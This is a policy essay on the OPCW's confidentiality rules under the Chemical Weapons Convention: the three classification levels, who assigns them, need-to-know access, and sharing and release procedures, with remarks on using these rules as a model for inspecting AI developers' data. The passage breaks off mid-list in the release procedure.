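# Classification levels and breach remedies under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex, and their use as a model for AI developer data

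## The treaty, its inspectors and the secrets they handle

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors into military sites and commercial chemical plants to check that countries comply. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They see information their hosts want kept secret, such as the plan of a military depot or a list of a factory's customers and what each of them buys. The Convention's Confidentiality Annex, which has 23 paragraphs, and a much longer set of rules under it govern what the inspectors and the OPCW may do with such information and what happens if it leaks.

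### What the Convention bans and how the OPCW checks

A country that joins the Convention (a "State Party") promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it has. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) counts a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one (a "precursor"), as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in types and amounts that fit that purpose. The final treaty kept this wording. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ink solvent that can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Because the substance alone does not reveal its intended use, inspectors visit ordinary factories to examine production records, stock figures and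 equipment, which also hold many of the factory's trade secrets.

Verification begins with a declaration that each government must send the OPCW within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. The declaration must state whether the government has chemical weapons, exactly where they are and how many. It must also list the weapons plants the government has had since 1 January 1946, and any laboratories and test sites it has used since then mainly for developing such weapons. Inspectors verify the stocks and monitor their destruction. Governments also file an initial declaration, and then one every year, for civilian plants that make or handle relevant chemicals above certain quantities, using figures the companies supply.

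In a routine inspection, a team visits a declared site and compares what it finds with the declaration. For some sites, the OPCW and the government first negotiate a facility agreement that sets which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read and how they take samples. In August 2015 the OPCW completed its 3,000th inspection of the chemical industry alone (Diplomat Magazine, 2015).

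A State Party that believes another is breaking the ban can request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW sends a team at short notice to any place on the other's territory, declared or undeclared. The host must receive the team but may negotiate over what the inspectors see, for instance by covering equipment or opening only rooms that they pick at random. The treaty's term for this is managed access. The accusing government may also send an observer if the host agrees.

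### Who does what

All 193 States Parties sit in the Conference of the States Parties (the Conference), the OPCW's highest body, which holds a regular session each year. Its 31st session opened on 23 November 2026, with 21 seats on the Executive Council up for election, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Executive Council is a smaller body of elected States that acts between the Conference's sessions. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, including inspectors. It carries out verification and assists the other two bodies, according to *Technical Secretariat* by NACWC, India's office for the treaty. The Director-General heads the Secretariat, and the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior has held the post since July 2026. The Annex gives the Director-General, rather than the Secretariat as a whole, the main responsibility for protecting secrets.

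Every State Party must also designate a National Authority, which the OPCW describes as the focal point for contact with the Organisation and other States Parties. The Indian office just mentioned is one.

### The bargain

The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017), the detailed rulebook under the Annex, describes inspections as an exchange. States Parties accept intrusive checks and disclose what is needed to show that they comply. In return, they get credible assurance that inspectors will try not to learn things unrelated to the treaty and will guard whatever they do learn.

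OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets a State Party take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect its secrets, provided that it still demonstrates compliance. The Policy explicitly forbids a State Party to use the label "confidential" to conceal non-compliance or to withhold information that the Convention requires the OPCW to pass on to other members.

Inspectors therefore have to sort information by its relevance to the treaty. The OPCW needs some of it to do its job, and the State Party has to provide that information. Some has nothing to do with chemical weapons, but the host reveals it either deliberately, to settle a doubt, or accidentally, as the team walks round the site. Some is both unrelated and sensitive, so the host may keep the inspectors away from it. The OPCW acknowledges that the sorting depends heavily on the circumstances of each case.

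When host and inspectors disagree about how to classify a piece of information, the rules give each side some control over it. If the team still maintains, after full consultation, that something it has gathered is relevant to compliance, the host cannot object to its inclusion in the preliminary findings. But the team may not take information that the host regards as confidential off the site without the host's consent if the host has received no copy of it. A government with something to hide would thus do better to keep inspectors out of a room than to dispute their notes afterwards, though it would still have to demonstrate compliance some other way.

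Secrecy can also go too far. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, written while the negotiations were still under way, thought that the treaty might put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control agreement. But he also argued that overly strict rules can deprive people of the openness that gives them confidence in a treaty. He pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The Agency had had few cases of alleged staff misconduct, none of them very significant, and the complaint he heard in 1991 was that it told the public too little. The Policy makes some room for this worry, since the Director-General must weigh the benefits of spreading general information about the treaty when deciding whether something is confidential.

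### The layers of law

The obligation to protect secrets starts in two passages of the Convention itself. Article VIII(5) requires the OPCW to verify "in the least intrusive manner possible" consistent with doing the job properly and on time, to request only the information it needs, and to take every precaution to protect what it learns about civil and military activities. Article VII(6) binds the States Parties, which receive confidential information because the OPCW circulates declarations and reports among them. They must treat it as confidential and use it only in connection with their rights and obligations under the Convention.

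The Confidentiality Annex comes next and has the same treaty force. Its four parts are:

- **Part A**, general principles, among them the rule that the OPCW asks for the minimum of data, the Director-General's responsibility, and the need to know, meaning that staff see confidential information only if their task requires it;
- **Part B**, the employment and conduct of Secretariat staff;
- **Part C**, the protection of sensitive sites and data during inspections;
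- **Part D**, what happens after a breach or an alleged breach.

The Annex deliberately leaves much of the detail to the Conference. It requires a classification system but does not contain one. The Conference must also approve procedures for releasing classified information outside the OPCW, recommendations for handling breaches, and rules for the Confidentiality Commission, which settles disputes over breaches. The Conference did all of this in a single document, the Policy on Confidentiality, which has eleven parts and runs to more than 60 pages.

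The Secretariat's internal instructions rank below the Policy. They include a Manual of Confidentiality Procedure, administrative directives from the Director-General, and an inspection manual with detailed rules for teams in the field.

The layers differ in how easily they can be changed. States Parties can alter the Annex only through the Convention's article on amendments. Any State Party or the Director-General can propose a change to the Policy, and the proposal goes through the Executive Council to the Conference for approval. The Director-General must then adjust the directives without delay and see that staff receive training, preferably within three months. This arrangement let the negotiators fix the principles in 1992 and leave decisions about stamps, safes and computers to the people who would work with them.

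### From Geneva to the present text

Countries negotiated the Convention at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where France proposed in 1989 that the provisions on confidential information be put together in one annex. The other delegations agreed. Two years later, Greco found the result still fragmentary. He thought the draft of Part D was vague and wanted it to distinguish between kinds of breach and name the body responsible for each. An appendix already set out four categories of information, based on whether it could go to the public, to States Parties, to the Secretariat alone, or nowhere beyond the inspected facility. The classification levels the OPCW eventually adopted are based on the damage a leak would do, and the OPCW decides separately who receives the information.

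Governments meanwhile tried out inspections on their own territory. Britain ran four trials at military facilities, giving inspectors access to places chosen at random, and concluded that a team could effectively inspect even a nuclear weapons store without learning its secrets. The United States tested an approach suggested by East Germany, in which inspectors move to a more intrusive stage only if the previous one leaves doubts. These exercises showed that a willing host could arrange such access, but they were weaker evidence about visits the host had not invited. In 1991 the delegations had still not agreed whether a host could refuse a challenge inspection. The American government, which had until then supported mandatory inspections, was leaning towards a limited right of refusal.

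The main Western chemical industry associations supported the treaty in principle, met the negotiators regularly in Geneva and insisted on protection for business information. They particularly liked having a negotiated agreement for each plant, since it could take account of what was sensitive there. Sweden wanted to drop these agreements because of their cost, and also pointed out that the Secretariat would then not have to keep detailed information about the plants in its files.

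The Confidentiality Annex had become the third annex of the draft treaty by August 1992, but the Policy took longer. After the Convention was signed in 1993, a Preparatory Commission began building the future OPCW, and one of its expert groups, under Antony Taubman of Australia, worked on confidentiality. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995), dated 23 June, contained a complete draft of the Policy. The group said it had not resolved how national courts might deal with people who leak, or whether anyone should compensate the victims, and no delegation had made a further proposal on compensation. The Commission adopted the draft that July and applied it to its own work in the meantime.

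The Conference adopted the Policy at its first session in May 1997, shortly after the Convention took effect. A correction of March 2000 only removed leftover references to the draft. The Conference made substantive amendments in November 2005 and November 2017, which produced the version now in force. The 1995 draft gave disks, tapes and diskettes as examples of "computer material", where the present text refers to computing and communications devices. The general policy on staff now expressly includes consultants and other contracted personnel, whom the draft's version did not mention. The rules for inspections now also apply to other missions, such as the fact-finding missions that the OPCW has sent to Syria.

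### Where the company stands

The Convention binds governments, not chemical companies, and each government has to use national law to make its own industry comply. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that helps countries write such laws, explains that States Parties must regulate chemical activities on their territory so that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes. National law requires companies to report to their government, which passes the information on to The Hague.

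China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced in *上海江苏三企业通过禁止化学武器组织现场视察* (2026) that OPCW inspectors had visited three plants in Shanghai and Jiangsu between 8 and 14 November, including one belonging to a Mitsubishi Gas Chemical plastics company. The ministry reported that the declared information matched the companies' activities, and counted these as the 565th, 566th and 567th inspections of China's civilian industry. The ministry published the names and the result itself. The OPCW's Policy bars the Director-General from publishing details of inspections in a particular country unless the information is unclassified and that country has requested or agreed to its release.

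Greco noted in 1991 that the draft Annex did not mention proposals from the companies whose plants inspectors would visit. He doubted that it should, and suggested instead that governments take account of companies' suggestions where necessary. The final rules give companies slightly more. The Director-General must consider possible damage to a commercial firm when judging whether information is confidential, and representatives of an inspected facility join the consultations on access. But the State Party that provides the information has the right to classify it, so a company must persuade its government to request the right treatment for its secrets. The company also depends on its government after a leak, because only States Parties and the OPCW can be parties before the Confidentiality Commission.

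Companies that build AI models hold training records, safety test results and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. If a future treaty set up an international organisation to check on AI development, its inspectors would need to see some of this data. Could rules written for chemical plants and weapons depots protect it well enough for governments and developers to let the inspectors in?

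## The three classification levels and who assigns them

The rules on access, leaks and punishment depend on someone first deciding whether a piece of information is confidential and how sensitive it is. Usually the government that supplied the information decides both. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality defines information broadly, to include photographs, computer files, chemical samples and any chemicals that earth, dust or a filter may carry. It also treats an inspector's clothes as a possible source, since a laboratory could work out from traces on them what a plant had been making. False or inaccurate data count as information too.

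### How information becomes confidential

Under paragraph 2(a) of the Confidentiality Annex, information can become confidential in two ways. A State Party can designate information as confidential if the OPCW obtained it from that State Party and it refers to that State Party. The Annex does not require a reason. The Director-General can also judge that unauthorised disclosure "could reasonably be expected to cause damage" to the State Party concerned or to the mechanisms for carrying out the Convention.

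The condition that information must both come from a government and refer to it matters when one government reports on another. Suppose a State Party gives the Secretariat evidence that its neighbour is hiding a weapons plant. Read literally, the Annex lets neither government designate the evidence as confidential, because the accuser is not its subject and the neighbour did not supply it, so the Director-General would have to judge whether it is. The Policy does let a State Party set the level of any confidential information it provides, whoever the information is about, so the accuser could at least choose how strictly the OPCW protected its evidence.

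In making this judgement, the Director-General or a delegate must weigh four factors:

- the potential for disclosure to damage a State Party, one of its companies or other bodies, one of its nationals, the Convention or the OPCW;
- the potential for disclosure to give a particular person, State or organisation an advantage over others;
- the basic requirement for effective verification of compliance;
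- the benefits of spreading general information about how the treaty works, which can win it acceptance and credibility.

The Policy does not say how much weight each factor carries. The damage and selective advantage that disclosure could bring favour secrecy, while the benefits of publicity favour openness. Effective verification could favour either, because governments need data to judge one another's compliance, but inspectors get more cooperation from hosts who trust them to protect information. Some cases are easy. The number of inspections worldwide in a year gives no competitor an edge and helps the public follow the treaty, so a Director-General could comfortably leave it unclassified. One company's monthly output figures would help a rival and add almost nothing to public understanding.

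The Director-General "shall" weigh the four factors, whereas a State Party "could also consider" them when it decides whether its own information is confidential. States Parties therefore have more freedom, as long as they do not hide non-compliance or withhold what the treaty entitles other members to see.

### The thresholds of harm

All confidential information must carry one of three levels, which the Policy distinguishes by the damage a leak would do.

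| Level | Threshold of harm from unauthorised disclosure | Examples in the Policy |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW RESTRICTED | "would be prejudicial" to the Convention's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a State Party, a commercial or governmental body, or a national of a State Party | Declarations and annual reports that the State Party judges to be this sensitive; general reports on the results of verification; information that the Convention requires the OPCW to supply to all States Parties; routine confidential correspondence; less sensitive internal working papers |
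| OPCW PROTECTED | "may cause substantial damage" to any of the same interests | Declarations and annual reports that the State Party judges to be this sensitive; unpublished information about production processes; technical information about products; general information about commercial transactions and costs; inspection reports; inspection plans; facility agreements; the Secretariat's evaluations of declarations |
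| OPCW HIGHLY PROTECTED | "would cause serious damage" to the Convention's effectiveness, credibility or aims, or, in terms of national security or commercial secrecy, to the interests of the same States, bodies and people | Declarations and annual reports that the State Party judges to be this sensitive; samples and the results of analysing them; especially sensitive information that a State Party specially provides; details normally seen only during an inspection, such as process flow diagrams, photographs and plans of the site, process data, and customer lists with the quantities sold |

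The Policy does not define "prejudicial", "substantial" or "serious", so readers have to infer the scale mostly from the examples. RESTRICTED and HIGHLY PROTECTED require that disclosure *would* do harm, while PROTECTED requires only that it *may*. Information with a small chance of causing very grave harm therefore fits the scale awkwardly. Read literally, the Policy puts it in PROTECTED, because the serious damage is possible but not expected.

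The Policy bases the classification level on how much damage disclosure could do and how much selective advantage it could give someone, but the thresholds for the levels mention only damage. If information would enrich one trader without obviously hurting anybody, an official must choose its level by judging how much that advantage harms the market, the company or the treaty. The thresholds also lack a separate test for whether someone could use the information to endanger the public, a gap that matters for AI.

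The Policy lists declarations as examples under all three levels, with the same wording each time. The rules therefore allow one government to mark its annual declaration RESTRICTED because it regards the figures as nearly public, and another to mark an equivalent declaration HIGHLY PROTECTED. The Policy asks governments to take the thresholds into account, but it also states that the examples do not affect a State Party's "primary authority" to classify what it provides. OPCW (2008), a supplement for National Authorities, goes further and recognises the State Party's "ultimate authority" over both the classification level and the method of delivery.

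The level determines how strictly people must guard an item, but access depends on the need-to-know rule, so even HIGHLY PROTECTED information goes to every State Party when the Convention requires it. The prefix "OPCW" distinguishes the labels from national markings, which may use similar words with a different meaning.

### Who assigns the level

A State Party sets the classification level of the confidential information it provides. If it sends something that looks confidential but has no marking, the Director-General or a delegate assigns a provisional level and promptly consults the State Party, which can confirm, change or remove it. In practice, the unit that receives the document checks it, with help from the Secretariat's Office of Confidentiality and Security.

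The Secretariat classifies the documents it writes. The author of a report or memorandum marks it provisionally, taking into account the levels of existing OPCW documents on the same matter, and the branch head supervises the marking. The Director-General or a delegate may set the definitive level. The Policy requires an internal procedure to keep these decisions consistent within the Secretariat, but it contains no such procedure for the levels governments choose.

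The host may set an initial classification level during an inspection, or earlier while negotiating the facility agreement, and that level takes effect immediately. Where no agreement exists, the inspection team should encourage the host to name a level whenever it discloses something confidential. If an inspector learns something sensitive that the host has not classified, the inspector must treat it as HIGHLY PROTECTED unless the host specifies otherwise.

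This default is much stricter than the rule at headquarters in The Hague, where an incoming unmarked document may receive any provisional level. The difference makes sense because an official at headquarters can compare the document with the thresholds and contact the government that sent it, while an inspector who has glimpsed a control panel may not know what its settings would be worth to a competitor.

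The default also covers sensitive information unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors must not record such information or pass it on. If it still reaches the Secretariat, by accident or by agreement with the host, staff must classify it as HIGHLY PROTECTED unless the host chooses another level.

Inspectors cannot overrule a host on classification. Even when they include a fact in their findings against the host's wishes, they must protect it at the level the host prescribes.

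### Documents made from other documents

The OPCW produces much of the information it holds, such as evaluations, analyses and inspection reports, drawing on what governments have supplied. A new document must carry at least the classification level of its most sensitive source, unless the government that supplied the information consents to a lower one, or the Director-General or someone the Director-General has empowered authorises it. The Policy names the Head of the Office of Confidentiality and Security as such a person.

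The author must also give the new document a higher level than any of its sources if combining them reveals more sensitive information. For example, a plant's yearly purchases of a raw material and its yearly output might each be RESTRICTED, but together they show how efficiently the plant converts one into the other, which a rival might pay to know.

One HIGHLY PROTECTED figure can therefore raise a long and otherwise harmless report to the top level. To limit this effect, the Policy lets authors mark each paragraph with its own level, so that the Secretariat can more easily circulate the less sensitive parts, or move all the confidential material into an annex. Either way, the whole document still carries the highest marking of anything in it.

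### Duration and declassification

A government may state how long its classification should last; otherwise, the Policy assumes that the duration is unlimited. The Director-General must review the Secretariat's own classified holdings from time to time. For documents that governments supplied, however, the Director-General may occasionally seek their written consent to declassification, for example when clearing out old records, but is not required to do so.

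Changing the level follows the same lines of authority as setting it. If the government that originated an item asks for a new level, the Secretariat must make the change, although the Director-General may first discuss the consequences. Other States Parties that received the item, and Secretariat staff who use it and rank as branch head or above, can also request a change, but they must show a clear operational need. If the information came from a government, that government must also agree in writing.

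Declassification also requires written consent from the State Party that supplied the information. A document the Secretariat wrote itself needs the written consent of any State Party it refers to in a way that influenced its original classification. A government can thus keep an OPCW analysis of its own industry classified. The declassification rules provide no way to override a refusal.

Consent to declassify information does not include consent to publish it. Releasing information outside the OPCW and its members' governments requires a separate process, whether or not it was ever confidential. The Secretariat could declassify an old inspection report and still not have permission to give it to a historian.

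### OPCW OFFICIAL

The Policy has no level below RESTRICTED. It treats information below that threshold as "not classified" and allows staff to mark it appropriately, but still protects it from release. In May 2024 the Secretariat announced that all unclassified material the OPCW handles would from then on carry the label OPCW OFFICIAL. In her *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024), then Deputy Director-General Odette Melono said the purpose was uniformity and confirmed that procedures for the three existing levels would not change.

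Melono called the OPCW OFFICIAL label a new classification level, which is slightly confusing because the Policy defines the material it covers as unclassified. The label has no threshold of harm in the Policy, and the Secretariat introduced it by updating its internal procedures, whereas a new level of confidentiality in the Policy would need the Conference's approval. The label is probably useful because it shows that someone has made a decision about the page, while an unmarked page could be harmless or its author could have forgotten to mark it.

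The 2017 revision is the newest version of the Policy listed on OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* web page. In May 2026, OPCW still described its system for exchanging files with governments as carrying "classified and unclassified documents" (OPCW, 2026), so the older vocabulary has survived alongside the new label.

### A pesticide plant, step by step

An imaginary plant makes phosphorus trichloride and turns it into an insecticide. Phosphorus trichloride can also be used to make nerve agents, so the government has to declare the plant if it produces enough of the chemical. Three documents from this plant show how the rules combine.

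The annual declaration identifies the plant and gives its approximate production. The company supplies the figures, and officials at the National Authority consider the effects of a leak. Competitors could probably guess the plant's rough output already, but confirmation might weaken the company's position with its suppliers. The officials decide that disclosure would be prejudicial but would not cause substantial damage, so they choose RESTRICTED. They also limit the classification to ten years. If they had left the duration blank, it would have been unlimited.

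The pesticide plant is only one entry in a national declaration. If another factory's entry is PROTECTED, the declaration's cover must be marked PROTECTED, but the officials can mark each section separately so that the pesticide plant's entry remains RESTRICTED. If they forget to mark the document at all, the Secretariat assigns a provisional level and contacts them.

The process flow diagram is more sensitive. It shows the order of the reactors, tanks and pipes and what passes between them, which helps inspectors check whether the equipment matches the declared production and whether someone could have diverted material. A rival could use it to copy the process. The Policy lists such diagrams under HIGHLY PROTECTED, and the host in this example agrees with that level when the inspectors arrive. The host could have chosen differently, because the Policy also lists unpublished information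 about production processes under PROTECTED. A simplified drawing without temperatures or volumes might reasonably receive that lower level.

If the inspectors only read the diagram on site, the Secretariat never formally classifies it, but the team must treat it as at least HIGHLY PROTECTED during the visit. If the host lets them take a copy to The Hague, the copy keeps its HIGHLY PROTECTED marking. If the manager had shown them the diagram without stating a level, the inspectors would have had to treat it the same way.

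The inspection report is the hardest to classify because it draws on both the declaration and the diagram. The Policy gives inspection reports as an example of PROTECTED information. Suppose the draft repeats the production figure from the declaration, describes two reactors using volumes and temperatures from the diagram, and concludes that the inspectors found no discrepancy. The reactor details raise the whole report to HIGHLY PROTECTED. Marking each paragraph would show readers that the production figure is only RESTRICTED, but the cover would still be marked HIGHLY PROTECTED.

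The team leader might remove the reactor details and write only that the equipment matched the diagram. Under a strict reading of the rule, the report would still be HIGHLY PROTECTED because the inspectors used the diagram to reach their conclusion. The simplest solution is for the host to confirm in writing that the shortened report reveals nothing from the diagram, so that it can go out as PROTECTED. The Policy covers revisions of this kind, giving the example of an inspection report that omits sensitive material so that more people can read it.

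Ten years later, the RESTRICTED classification on the plant's entry in the declaration expires. The diagram and the report had no time limit, so they keep their levels even if the company has since demolished the plant. Changing either level would require the government's written consent.

### The risk of over-classification

Letting governments choose the level creates a risk of over-classification. An official who marks a document too low may have to answer to an angry company or defence ministry, but marking it too high has almost no consequences for that official. The Secretariat cannot lower the level without consent.

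Delivery procedures do little to discourage governments from choosing a higher classification level. Under the 2008 guidance, a government representative had to hand over any confidential document by appointment, in a specified room at headquarters and in front of two staff members. That gave governments a reason to leave trivial papers unclassified, but not to choose RESTRICTED over HIGHLY PROTECTED, because the procedure was the same for both. The electronic alternative, the Secure Information Exchange System, requires nearly everything sent through it to be encrypted, whatever the classification, so choosing a higher level adds no extra step for the sender.

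Over-classification makes extra work for people other than the classifier. Copying HIGHLY PROTECTED material requires a standing order or the recorded consent of an authorised senior staff member other than the person copying it, and staff must number each copy. Secretariat staff who want to use an over-classified figure in a report must raise the report's level, leave the figure out, or write to the government for permission. If too many routine papers carry the top marking, staff may also find it harder to tell which ones need the most care.

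However, over-classification does limited damage to openness. Other States Parties still receive whatever the Convention entitles them to, at any level. Lower markings would do little for the public, because the main obstacle to publication is the rule that the OPCW does not publish even unclassified information from a government without that government's consent.

The case for letting governments control classification starts from a bargain in which they give access in return for protection. If they lose that control, the argument goes, they will disclose less. This is less convincing for declarations, which governments have a legal duty to submit. The choice of level should make little difference to whether they file, although a nervous government might file late or supply as little detail as possible. The argument is more convincing for inspections, where the host has real discretion over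 sensitive material unrelated to the treaty, and a plant manager deciding whether to open a drawer has good reason to care who will classify its contents.

Published figures are not enough to determine how common over-classification is. OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025) reported that the Secretariat had received 2,338 documents through the system since its launch in 2014, and that 14.8 per cent of them were unclassified. That leaves about 1,990 classified documents, but the note does not break them down by classification level.

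This share is a poor guide to the OPCW's holdings as a whole. The system exists mainly to replace the diplomatic pouch for classified documents, so governments have less reason to use it for anything else, and the true share of classified material may be lower. Only 67 States Parties had registered by April 2025, and 69 a year later. Most of the documents were declarations and amendments to them. Some of the others concerned running the system, which may account for part of the unclassified share. A count also cannot show whether the classified documents deserved their markings, which would require comparing a sample of them with the thresholds.

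The Policy requires the Director-General to estimate every year how many confidential items the Secretariat has received, generated, stored and distributed, but it does not require a breakdown by level. Adding one would take little work and would at least show whether most material is classified at the highest level.

Changing the unlimited default duration would be another sensible place to start. A fixed term, renewable in writing, would let old classifications lapse without taking control away from any government. A production figure that a government submitted in 1998 and marked HIGHLY PROTECTED with no time limit still has that classification today, unless the government has agreed in writing to change it.

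## Who may see the information, and what stays at the inspected site

Even the highest classification level does not determine who receives a piece of information. If the government in the pesticide example had marked the plant's annual declaration HIGHLY PROTECTED instead of RESTRICTED, the Secretariat would have had to number its copies and track who held them, but every other member government could still have obtained the declaration. The process flow diagram is also marked HIGHLY PROTECTED, yet it may never leave the plant.

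The Confidentiality Annex requires the Director-General to regulate access to confidential information "in accordance with its classification", and limits dissemination within the OPCW to people who need to know. Under the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality, an item's classification determines how staff store, copy and send it, and how rigorously an official must check a person's claim to see it. Officials decide separately who may receive the item, based on its subject matter and what each person needs it for. A high enough clearance therefore does not entitle someone to open every document up to that level.

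### Need to know

Nobody in the OPCW, including Secretariat staff and members of bodies such as the Executive Council, can claim access to confidential information "by virtue of status or level alone". A division director therefore cannot call up a factory's file out of general interest, but a junior analyst who has to check that factory's declaration can.

Within the Secretariat, access depends mainly on the specific job a staff member has to do. The Director-General makes the final decision on who needs a particular item, subject to the Convention. Once officials have established that someone needs the information, the OPCW must share it with suitable protection, whatever its classification level. For example, a unit that withheld a HIGHLY PROTECTED report from the evaluators who needed it would be going against the Policy.

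How much the rule limits access depends on how narrowly managers define each job. Someone whose job covers "industry verification" in general could claim a need to see data on thousands of plants. Several procedures are meant to limit such claims and record who saw what.

### Controls inside the Secretariat

Every post must have a formal description before anyone takes it up. The description specifies what confidential information, if any, the holder needs. Access therefore depends on the post, and someone who changes posts should lose access to anything the new description does not cover.

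Access must then be granted by one of certain senior executives, who can do so only for staff they supervise and only if the subject is directly relevant to the recipient's duties. The Director-General sets the criteria and can review any decision. For PROTECTED and HIGHLY PROTECTED material, the authorisation must refer explicitly to the person's professional functions. For HIGHLY PROTECTED material, it must also set out the scope of access in writing, case by case, so permission to see one plant's flow diagrams would not normally extend to another's.

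The Secretariat must notify a State Party at least 30 days before it clears a staff member for confidential information about activities on that State Party's territory. The same period applies to appointments and reorganisations that would give staff such access. For inspectors, the notice proposing them as inspectors meets this requirement. The Secretariat also keeps a register of the staff who regularly see confidential information about each country.

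Neither the Annex nor the Policy attaches a veto to this notice, so a government can object to an analyst it distrusts, but the Director-General does not have to accept the objection. Governments have more power over inspectors, because the Convention's Verification Annex lets them refuse a proposed inspector in writing. This is slightly odd, since an analyst in The Hague who reads every report from a country may learn more of its secrets than an inspector who visits one plant.

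The Secretariat must also record each person who has seen an item, with the date and time. Computer users must log on and off so that nobody can use a colleague's identity, and the Policy requires regular audits of the computer records. For HIGHLY PROTECTED items, the Secretariat must be able to establish at any moment who has them. These records are mainly useful after a leak, when investigators can use them to identify people to question. They cannot stop an authorised reader from memorising a customer list.

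Copying is a particular risk because each copy can give someone else access. Copies of HIGHLY PROTECTED information require consent and must be numbered, and the person who consents can insist that a colleague supervise the copying. Unneeded copies go back to a filing clerk, who files or destroys them and records what was done. If a numbered copy turns up in the wrong place, investigators can trace it to the person who received it.

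Finally, the Secretariat replaces the names of facilities with codes. The Annex requires it to handle and store information in a form that prevents direct identification of the facility, as far as effective verification allows. An expert might still recognise a facility from its product and output. Some staff must also be able to link the code to the facility so that they can compare an inspection report with the declaration.

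The main differences between the levels inside the Secretariat are as follows:

| Control | OPCW RESTRICTED | OPCW PROTECTED | OPCW HIGHLY PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for a staff member's access | The person's duties require it | Authorisation also refers explicitly to the person's functions | Authorisation also sets out the scope in writing, case by case |
| Record of access | Name, date and time | The same | The same, plus continuous tracking of who holds the item |
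| Copying | As few copies as possible, all marked | The same | Also needs a standing order or the recorded consent of another, senior staff member; staff number each copy |
| Goes to all States Parties if the Convention requires it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

More ordinary rules deal with carelessness. Staff may not discuss confidential matters where they cannot control who is listening. Someone must supervise and record any repair to the classified computer network, since a technician with physical access could otherwise bypass most of the controls above.

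### What every government receives

Member governments do not have to pass these tests to see one another's declarations. Under paragraph 2(b) of the Annex, the Secretariat must routinely provide every State Party with the data it requires to be sure that the others are still complying. These data include:

- the initial and annual reports and declarations that other States Parties file;
- general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification;
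- anything else that the Convention requires the OPCW to supply to all States Parties, such as the final report of a challenge inspection.

The Policy reconciles this with the need-to-know principle by presuming that each State Party has an "unquestionable need to know", so Secretariat officials must provide the data without seeking approval in each case. One country's declaration can therefore reach 192 other governments.

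Some of those governments will have competing chemical industries, and under an AI treaty with the same rule, rival governments would receive data about one another's developers. If governments couldn't see one another's declarations, they would have to rely entirely on the Secretariat's judgement, and few would be happy to give up their own weapons on that basis. But each additional recipient is another possible source of leaks.

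However, the Annex's list of information that goes out routinely does not name facility agreements or reports on individual routine inspections, which contain more of a plant's technical detail. Before an inspection report goes beyond the Secretariat and the inspected country, staff must process it into a less sensitive form where necessary. A competitor's government can therefore learn that a plant exists and roughly how much it makes, but should not learn from this source how the plant makes it.

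If a government wants more than the routine data, for example to clear up a suspicion about a neighbour, the Director-General or a single senior official with delegated authority must confirm that the government needs the information. Any State Party that supplied the information, or that the information concerns, must also agree. The neighbour can therefore block the release, although it cannot block the release of its declaration.

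OPCW's 2008 guidance for National Authorities restricted how confidential documents were handed over. Normally, only a country's permanent representative or an alternate could collect them, and anyone else needed written authorisation in advance. If a document's title was also confidential, the Secretariat's fax announcing that it was ready referred to it only as "a document". Each country received one copy of each confidential document prepared for meetings of the Council or the Conference, and Secretariat staff were not allowed to make another for it.

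Once a government has the information, its protection depends largely on that government. Each State Party must protect OPCW information at least as well as it protects comparable national secrets, so the same declaration may have very different safeguards in different countries. The Director-General can request details of how a State Party handles what it has received, which under the Policy include the names of the individuals who were given it. But the minimum expected of a reply is confirmation that the country's standards match its obligations, so a short letter could be enough. The OPCW relies on these assurances, and Melono told the Confidentiality Commission in 2024 that the support and cooperation of States Parties were essential to the integrity of the system.

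### Outside laboratories and experts

The OPCW sometimes has to share confidential information with people who work for neither the Secretariat nor a member government. The most important are the staff of designated laboratories, which analyse samples from inspections. A sample can reveal more than the inspectors were looking for. A laboratory testing for a nerve agent in residue from an insecticide reactor might also learn which catalyst the company uses.

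The Director-General or a single delegated official must approve each disclosure after establishing that the recipient needs the information for a task integral to the Convention. The recipient may receive only the minimum necessary. Everyone with access must be bound by a secrecy agreement, and the Secretariat may first assess how well the recipient would protect the information. After analyzing a sample, a laboratory must destroy or return it, and the inspected government must be told which.

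The Secretariat must also notify the government concerned that outsiders will have access. The Policy sets no minimum period for this notice, although it sets 30 days for the Secretariat's own staff. This omission is hard to justify, since the OPCW cannot discipline an outside chemist as it can an employee. One possible reason is that samples may need quick analysis, but even a short minimum would give the government a chance to raise a conflict of interest.

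Outsiders may pass the information on only to someone who needs it and has written authorisation from the Director-General or the delegate. The Director-General's annual report to the Conference must cover the access given to outsiders, including the number of items involved.

### Release beyond the OPCW and governments

The OPCW uses the word "release" for approved disclosure beyond the Organisation and the parts of member governments that work on the Convention. Those outside this group include newspapers, countries outside the treaty, other international organisations, and ministries in member countries that have nothing to do with the Convention. A National Authority therefore cannot treat a foreign declaration as general government property and send it to colleagues who promote exports.

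The Director-General can publish three kinds of unclassified information. The first is general information about how the treaty is working, provided it contains nothing specific to a State Party. The Conference approves a list of what this may include, such as declaration forms and summaries of the worldwide inspection programme. The second is information about the OPCW itself, except on security and personnel matters. The third is information about a particular State Party, which requires that State's request or consent. Publishing anything else requires a decision by the Executive Council or the Conference.

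Confidential information can leave the OPCW only for a restricted audience. The Policy's examples include a decision by the Council or the Conference to bring a matter before the United Nations Security Council. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The Director-General drafts a proposal explaining why the information is confidential and why the recipient needs it.
2. Staff remove or disguise details that the recipient does not need.
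3. The Director-General seeks written consent from any State Party that supplied the information or that it concerns, and consults the other parties involved.
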